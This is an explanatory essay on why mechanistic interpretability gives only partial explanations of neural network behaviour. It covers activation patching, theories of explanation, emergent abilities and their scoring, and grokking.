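# Why mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour are partial

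## What it would take to explain a neural network's behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find the mechanisms inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings come from an automatic training procedure rather than from a programmer. A behaviour is a regularity in the network's outputs that anyone can measure without looking inside it. For example, a language model might finish "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and do as well with other landmarks. The mechanism is whatever internal parts and interactions produce the behaviour.

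Researchers have proposed mechanisms for a fair number of behaviours, most of them simple. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing methods as limited to partial explanations of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make large models interesting. How partial an explanation is depends on what a complete explanation would contain, which philosophers of science were debating long before language models existed.

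### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. Interpretability researchers mostly picture this process the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Every component takes in the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back.

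The two kinds of component are attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLP layers), which work on one position at a time. MLP layers consist of neurons, each of which combines many inputs into a single number. After the last layer, a final step converts the running sum into a probability for every possible next token.

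A neural network's weights are its settings, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values its units take when it processes a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Training sets the weights using a loss, which is a penalty for bad predictions. For a language model, the loss on one token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. No one specifies how the network should arrive at its predictions.

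### Ablation and activation patching

To learn what a part of a network contributes, researchers can ablate it, which means removing it or replacing its activation to see how the output changes. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Setting the head's output to zero leaves the neuron with only "Peace", so the completion fails. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, so some experimenters use the part's average activation over a dataset instead.

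Ablation is imprecise because one activation may carry several kinds of information. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations hold the information that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of these could spoil the answer. Activation patching isolates one of them. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Anything the two prompts share stays constant, so it cannot have caused the shift. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify the parts that handle language.

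Copying activations between runs tests different things depending on the direction. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run on an altered prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the altered run into the good one tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can disagree, for example when either of two attention heads can do a job alone, so disabling one changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such "backup heads" in real models and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, making an important head look less important than it was.

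Results also depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that supply facts about landmarks. When they corrupted the landmark's name with random noise, a clear peak appeared around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as when they swapped in another landmark's name, where it no longer stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur in ordinary use. A patching result applies to a particular model, set of prompts and way of altering them, and it may not carry over when one of those changes.

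### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Experiments on neural networks are remarkably clean by the standards of other sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that interpretability researchers can read every weight, reproduce every output exactly, and intervene anywhere in the network to arbitrary precision. They compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body. Yet nobody can explain how a large model does most of what it does.

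A network's weights and input together fix every activation and every output probability. A sceptic may argue that the full list of weights is therefore already a complete causal account, and that anyone who asks for more wants a comforting story. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They note that a full trace of the computation on one input, with every multiplication written out, amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and consider it a poor one. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, are harsher. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of restating what a model does as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction.

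One thing the trace lacks is compression. For a model with several billion weights, the trace for a single token contains billions of multiplications, and the trace for the next prompt is another list of the same length, with nothing to indicate what the two have in common. By contrast, one could describe a pendulum by recording its position at every instant, or by writing down an equation and a starting point from which all the positions follow. Someone who has the equation understands the pendulum better. But compression alone does not make an explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and no more enlightening.

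The other shortcoming concerns "what if" questions, where the sceptic has a better case than the charge of fallacy suggests. Anyone who has the weights can find out what any change would do by making it and running the network again. But this answers only one question at a time, and only after someone has thought to ask it. With the invented "Nobel Peace" circuit, a reader can predict that any change which stops "Nobel" from reaching the neuron will lose "Prize", and that changes elsewhere will not matter. The sceptic is right that no further causes lie behind the weights, but researchers want a description at a level where one statement covers many cases.

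This means that what counts as an explanation depends partly on who is asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

### Four questions about one behaviour

A request to explain a behaviour usually includes several questions. One example is a request to explain why GPT-2 small completes the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

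A full explanation of a network's behaviour would cover four things: what the network does, which algorithm it follows, which parts carry out that algorithm, and why training produced those parts, working in that way. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small supplies "Mary", the name that has appeared only once, and behavioural tests can establish how reliably it does this. It might detect the repeated name, rule it out and copy the name that remains. It might instead copy the second name in the sentence, which gives the same answer here but the wrong one if the sentence opens with "Mary and John". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the behaviour to a set of attention heads, including "name movers" that copy whatever name they attend to. Even a perfect map of these heads would not explain why training produced them, because other arrangements could have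 lowered the loss too.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and why its strategy is appropriate, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put matrix multiplication and the chips that perform it at the implementation level, so they can say that researchers already know essentially everything about that level. Assigning the steps of an algorithm to particular attention heads links the algorithmic and implementation levels. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this localization, a term from biology. The question about training has no obvious place in Marr's scheme, which describes how a finished system works but not how it came about.

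Explaining one output is also a smaller task than explaining a regular behaviour. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A standard tool can highlight the label as the part of the image that influenced this classification, but it cannot explain why CLIP relies on labels or predict the effect of other labels. Researchers who examined the network's interior found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made this kind of error predictable.

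### What counts as an explanation

Philosophers have offered several accounts of scientific explanation, and interpretability research borrows from more than one. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to show that it follows from general laws and the particular circumstances. On this account, a metal rod lengthened because someone heated it and all metals expand when heated. An obvious objection is that this leaves out how heating lengthens the rod. We can explain that by describing how the heated atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart.

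James Woodward's account starts from intervention. As Millière and Buckner present it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. Ablation and patching are attempts at exactly such interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, spell out how far each kind of evidence reaches, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

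- If some activations correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer might still play no part in producing it.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say so for the prompts tested. That does not make this *the* refusal mechanism, or show that it will hold up against new attacks.
- A claim that a particular change would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt is stronger again, and Joshi and colleagues think such claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

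Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon. Under this definition, explaining a network's behaviour takes more than listing its causes. A patching experiment may show that an attention head matters, but a mechanistic explanation must also include what the head does, what it receives and from where, and how its output leads to the answer.

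Craver later distinguished phenomenal models, which describe or predict a phenomenon, from models that explain it, according to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026). An explanatory model with gaps is a mechanism sketch, and the gaps are often hidden behind words such as "processes" or "detects". A how-possibly model has no gaps but describes only a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, while a how-actually model describes the mechanism that does produce it. For example, the claim "some heads detect the repeated name" is a sketch. A program that correctly completes sentences containing a repeated name is a how-possibly model of GPT-2 small until someone shows that its steps correspond to steps inside the network.

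Ayonrinde and Jaburi condense much of this into four conditions. A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, they propose, is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers only the network itself, the function from a prompt to next-token probabilities. It leaves out the software around the network, such as search tools and the rules for choosing among likely tokens. People use the whole system, so an explanation of the network may not explain what the system does.

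An *ontic* explanation refers to real entities. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off the desk, their explanation is causal but not ontic, because the aether doesn't exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify one theory of grokking (a network's sudden late improvement in training) as non-ontic. The theory relies on a hypothesised quantity called circuit efficiency.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without a gap. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, and laws stated without a mechanism. It also excludes statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", which leaves out the chambers, valves and muscle.

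An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The claim that a certain head copies the unrepeated name is easier to falsify than the claim that it "helps with grammar", because it rules out far more patching results.

The ontic condition is the most contentious. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without regarding only one of these as the real level. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and different purposes may favour different divisions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have an argument in reply, adapted from the defence of realism about electrons. They argue that if an explanation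 keeps predicting a network's activations successfully, layer after layer, it would be a miracle if the things it mentions did not exist. This reasonably supports the claim that the parts in a successful explanation are real. It gives much weaker support to their further claim that each network has a unique ideal explanation, because several divisions might predict equally well. The ontic condition survives the objection if it requires real parts but not a single correct list of them.

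### From behaviour to mechanism

If outputs revealed the mechanism, nobody would need to open the network. The argument that they do not runs as follows.

1. Many different mechanisms can compute the same function from inputs to outputs.
2. Behavioural evidence consists only of inputs and the outputs that followed.
3. Anyone who gathers such evidence tests a finite number of inputs, almost always a tiny share of the possible ones.
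4. The evidence is therefore compatible with many mechanisms: those that compute the same function, and those that compute other functions which happen to agree on every tested input.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, give an exact example of two systems that behave identically but compute differently. They built both from noisy units to compute parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs is active. In one system the signal reaches the output through all the other units, with connections that loop back, while in the other it travels along a single chain. When an observer sets the input and reads the output at a fixed delay, the two systems give the same results with the same probabilities, so the observer cannot tell them apart however many trials they run. He and colleagues also prove that every network with loops has a loop-free counterpart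 that matches it at any chosen delay.

Something similar happens in ordinary training. Pythia-160m is a language model with 144 attention heads, and its developers trained it ten times from different random starting points. He and colleagues gave all ten versions the indirect object task, and each was between 91 and 99 per cent accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from a different prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. One head was enough in two versions, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining version, the smallest set they found had five heads.

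The ten versions do not compute exactly the same function, so only the parity pair establishes the premise. The head counts also describe which parts are used, and the same algorithm could run in one head or be spread over three. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports evidence that models with different parts can share an algorithm. In six language models from four families, a single shared direction of activity controls whether verbs agree with their subjects. Differences in parts may turn out to be much more common than differences in algorithm. An observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell which kind of difference is present.

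Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token prompts. Kästner and Crook say that exhaustive testing of real systems is often infeasible because the input space is so large. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a purely behavioural account must either leave out large regions of that space or group many inputs together, and either way it is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs.

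Behaviour is still useful evidence. Williams and colleagues stress that well-chosen tests can eliminate candidate algorithms, because algorithms that agree on easy cases often fail differently on hard ones. Reversing the order of the names, as above, rules out the "copy the second name" hypothesis in one step. The argument implies that such tests shrink the set of candidates without reducing it to one. Internal evidence can discriminate between candidates much better. For the two parity systems, recordings from a single interior unit favour the true system by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. But internal evidence does not always identify a single candidate either, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation.

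### A microprocessor as a test case

Seeing inside a system helps explain it only if the methods of analysis can turn recordings into understanding. Testing those methods requires a complicated system whose workings are already known. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the MOS 6502, from the chip family used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already worked out the chip's complete wiring, with its 3,510 transistors, from microscope photographs. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as an animal's behaviours and the transistors as its neurons.

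Computer science students learn a good explanation of how a processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then activates the circuits needed, for example to add the contents of two registers, and stores the result. Adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Standard neuroscience methods did not recover this picture. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, the equivalent of ablation. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were essential to only one game. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and that game happened to depend on an operation the others did not need. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that such transistors were specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording then looked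 for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as a physiologist might look for cells that respond to light. They found several with strong responses, but none had a direct role in setting brightness. A method for inferring which regions influence which identified some connections correctly and missed others.

The most instructive result came from reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important features of the processor, but Jonas and Kording still learned very little from finding them about how it processes information.

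*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) cautions that brains differ from processors in many ways, that the three games used only a narrow range of the chip's abilities, and that it applied the methods in a deliberately naive way. It also suggests that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip could have been made to repeat a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to isolating one operation by comparing two prompts that differ in one word. But they usually have no designer's diagram to check their answer against, so some have started to make networks whose workings are known in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes tools that compile a simple program directly into a network's weights. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers that implement a known circuit but have weights and activations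 resembling those of naturally trained models, so researchers can check whether a circuit-finding method gives the right answer.

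## Whether there is a definite behaviour to explain: emergent abilities

A striking pattern in test scores can come from the way the test is scored, so it helps to know that a behaviour is real before looking for its mechanism. Emergent abilities are the best-known case in language models. As researchers built larger models, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly, which suggested that something new had formed inside the network. Sceptics replied that the models had improved steadily and that the tests had hidden it. If the sceptics are right, researchers who look for a sudden change inside the network will not find one.

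### The original evidence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against model size, the curve stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it, and nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat part alone.

Published results contained several examples of emergent abilities. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a network's weights). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with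 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suspected its architecture was to blame. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had suggested.

These models are long out of date, and even in 2022 the thresholds varied between models. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored at about chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The threshold of 13 billion parameters for arithmetic therefore depends on the model family and how its developers trained it, as well as on the task.

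Wei and colleagues also noted that a test which gives credit only for a perfect answer could make gradual improvement look like a jump. For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not risen.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) develops this worry into a full argument. It starts from the well-established finding that average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability *p* that they give to the correct token rises smoothly too.

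Now suppose that a task needs an answer *n* tokens long, and that the scorer awards one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a point is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The expected number of wrong tokens is *n*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
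|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily as the first improves. The middle column rises from near failure to near success over the same range, but is almost flat below it. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the model gets a whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. A model whose per-token accuracy has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 will therefore seem to have learned nothing. The curve looks even sharper if developers train only a few large models, with big gaps in size between them.

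Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.31 to 0.34 while that of the most likely wrong option stays at 0.33, the score goes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring. With exact-match scoring, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, performance improved steadily. They also generated enough extra test questions to measure very low scores, and found that even the smallest model did better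 than chance.

For other model families, only published results were available. BIG-Bench uses 39 preferred metrics, and an existing hand-made list of emergent abilities contained examples under only four of them. Two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. If the jumps came from the models, they should have shown up under most reasonable metrics. Chance may also have contributed. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, each scored in many ways on about ten model families, so some combinations would show a jump by luck.

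In the most persuasive test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead scored each network by the share of images it reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks trained to classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they received credit only for getting every character in a short sequence right.

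In these cases, accuracy per token increases smoothly with model size, and raising it to the tenth power is enough to explain the jump without a separate mechanism. Interpretability researchers still need to explain why accuracy per token improves with size.

### When errors are not independent

The formula *p*<sup>*n*</sup> assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that all tokens are equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not hold in real models, but defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape. In their GPT-3 tests, accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicts when answers got longer.

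When token errors are far from independent, per-token accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model gets the whole answer right. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of tokens right on ten-token answers. If all its errors fall in a tenth of the answers, with every token in those answers wrong, it gets 90 per cent of answers exactly right. If every answer contains one wrong token, it gets none exactly right. With independent errors, it would get about 35 per cent. A model could move between these extremes without any change in its per-token accuracy.

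A smooth metric can also hide a real jump. Suppose that nine tokens of an answer are easy and the tenth depends on a calculation that the model cannot do. When the model learns the calculation, its per-token accuracy rises only from 0.9 to 1, while its exact-match score goes from 0 to 1. In this case the exact-match score is the better guide to what happened inside the network. Researchers cannot tell from the shape of one curve whether the ability appeared suddenly, so they have to look at which tokens the model gets wrong.

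One can also argue that exact success is the behaviour of interest, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, leaves open whether an ability still counts as emergent if it improves abruptly under a pass-or-fail metric but smoothly under a finer one.

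The pass-or-fail curve is the one to explain if we want to know when a model became useful, but neither curve is enough to determine whether the model's processing changed.

### Thresholds that survive a smoother metric

Model size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model can train on more or better text than a large one. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, although its training took less computation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted performance against the model's average loss on its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and used 12 datasets to test copies saved during training.

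At the same loss, models of different sizes performed about equally well. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

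They then replaced accuracy on the two exam benchmarks with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which has no built-in cutoff, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but that does not show that the models were learning the answers. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75, so the score can halve without the model learning anything about the questions.

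That weakens one part of the case against emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear under the Brier score, a continuous metric, but some of the smooth improvement may come from the model guessing less overconfidently. Their arithmetic results do not depend on the Brier score.

Du and colleagues still found a bend in the curve after the change of metric, but this is a more modest result than a sudden jump. Performance is flat while loss is above 2.2 and rises gradually as loss falls below it. The value 2.2 is specific to their setup, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Loss is also an average over all the training text, so it cannot identify which part of the network changed at the bend.

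### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

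As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose that each run either succeeds completely or fails completely, and that the share of successes rises from 45 to 55 per cent between two sizes. Average accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the most common result changes from failure to success. Someone who trains one model at each size may, by chance, see a large jump or no change at all. A sharp jump in accuracy can therefore come from a gradual change in the odds of success. Averaging over many runs can also hide how sharply individual networks differ.

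Zhao and colleagues checked whether their scoring had created the two groups. They replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously, and the groups remained. They also found a real minimum size, because no single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

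Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took a finished model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output step to random values, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer. At 10 per cent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all reached roughly the level of guessing or better. The 80 runs shared most of their weights, so they only roughly approximate 80 models trained separately. But they suggest that a jump in MMLU scores can come partly from learning the answer format, which requires a very different mechanism from learning law or history.

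The difficulty for explanation is clearest in a grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On new sentences that separate the two rules, most of the six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. The average score describes none of these models, and a mechanism proposed for how six-layer models form questions would apply to only some of them.

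### Looking for the jump inside the network

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities only in terms of performance, which has drawn criticism. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the same abilities would not look emergent if people had only ever built large models, because nobody would have seen small ones fail. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that emergence should mean an internal reorganisation that allows a new and often simpler description of the system. By that standard, a jump in scores is at most a hint of emergence, and the evidence for it has to come from the model's internals.

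Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a jump in ability that corresponded to a change inside the model. They studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words in a text. In a fully trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head might link a verb to its object, for example. The researchers measured how accurately they could read a sentence's grammatical structure from the attention heads at each stage of training. They also tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to similar ungrammatical ones.

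The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The grammatical attention pattern appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and scores on the grammar test began to rise sharply soon afterwards. All three training runs followed this order, and the changes were still abrupt when measured with continuous metrics.

The order of events does not show that the attention pattern caused the grammatical ability, and ablating the heads in a finished model would not show this either. A network may fail after losing a part only because its other parts have adapted to that part's presence. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended to grammatically related words. When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor the sharp rise in grammar scores appeared. After 100,000 steps,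 these models scored 0.67 on the grammar test, compared with 0.74 for normally trained models.

This is much better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it has limits. A score of 0.67 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also made the model worse at filling in words generally, so it may have disrupted more than grammar. Rewarding the pattern did not raise the grammar score above 0.74, and across training runs with different seeds, models with more of the pattern were not reliably better at grammar. Models seem to normally develop the pattern on the way to learning grammar, but the amount of it does not seem to determine how good at grammar they become.

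Similar evidence now exists for models that generate text. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence and the indirect object task, in which the model has to supply "Mary" rather than "John". Each ability appeared at different times in different runs, and in some small models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. The change was abrupt even when measured by the probability given to the correct token, which is a continuous measure.

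For each ability, Baherwani and colleagues took the first saved copy of the network that had it and the copy just before. They ran both on the same prompt and made selected attention heads in the earlier copy attend to the same words as in the later one, leaving everything else unchanged. Changing 16 heads in this way recovered most of the difference in performance. Evidently, the earlier copy could already do much of what the task required when those heads attended to the right words.

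They chose those 16 heads because changing each one alone had the largest effect on the same prompt, so the result shows that the patterns are enough for that prompt but is weaker evidence about others. The copied patterns also carry over the results of whatever the later network computed to determine where to attend. The experiment locates the missing step but doesn't explain how the network learned to perform it.

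To study learning directly, Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, each output depended on a few positions in the input, and the loss stayed flat for long periods before dropping suddenly. Each drop they examined coincided with attention heads beginning to attend to the right positions for one output. When they nudged attention towards the right positions from the start, the long flat periods vanished. The pattern was harder to learn with longer inputs and easier with more attention heads, perhaps because each head is another chance to find it. This partly explains why the ability arrives late and suddenly in training, but it is unknown whether the explanation carries over to larger models and harder abilities.

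### Predicting an ability before it appears

If an ability depends on an internal structure that forms first, that structure should give warning of the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on the ability to copy repeated text, which appears abruptly in training and depends on heads that attend to the previous token. He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The time at which previous-token attention passed a set level predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired copying (rank correlation 0.977). The warning typically came 975 steps before copying appeared, about 15 per cent of the way through the time needed to acquire it. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

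Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new models. For each model, the rule predicted a 300-step range in which the ability would appear. The ability appeared within that range in all 10 wider models and in 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language. Changing the learning rate or the number of examples per training step altered the delay by more than a factor of two, so the warning does not generally come a fixed number of steps in advance.

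His most useful experiment for explanation was designed to break the rule. He built a language in which attending to the previous token helped prediction independently of copying, and trained ten models in it that could not learn to copy. The rule wrongly predicted copying in all ten. Previous-token attention is a component of the copying mechanism, but it can form for other reasons, so its presence alone does not show that the rest of the mechanism will follow. A rule that also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms.

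*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that larger models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and from several families, acquire a set of skills in a fairly consistent order. It also finds that tasks represented by similar internal vectors have similar learning curves, so researchers can predict the learning curve of a new task without testing the model on it. A stable order is compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, since runs can go through the same sequence at different speeds. However, a vector can predict when a skill will appear without showing how the network performs it.

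These studies come closest to a mechanistic account for simple abilities: copying repeated text, completing short patterns and identifying the indirect object in small text-generating models, and telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BERT. In each case researchers have found an internal change that coincides with the improvement or comes shortly before it, and have altered that change to see how the ability was affected. None of the studies does this for the examples that made emergence famous, such as GPT-3's arithmetic or the exam questions in MMLU. Much of the jump in arithmetic performance came from how the answers were scored. The MMLU curve still bends under better scoring, but nobody has yet tied that bend to a particular change inside a model.

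## How a network computes and why training produced it: grokking

Grokking is a sudden jump in a neural network's accuracy on new examples, long after the network has learned its training examples perfectly. Researchers have found at most part of the mechanism behind the abilities in the previous section, but they have worked out almost completely how one small network does its task after this jump. They still disagree about why the jump takes so much training.

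### Generalising long after memorising

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in small transformers that had to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and goes back to 0 after 96, as a clock goes back to 1 after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of the possible equations and tested it on the other half.

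Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Many practitioners stop training when the loss on unseen data starts to rise. In this run, that loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so anyone following that rule would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When networks learning to combine permutations trained on roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each 1 per cent cut in training data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. For one complicated formula, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

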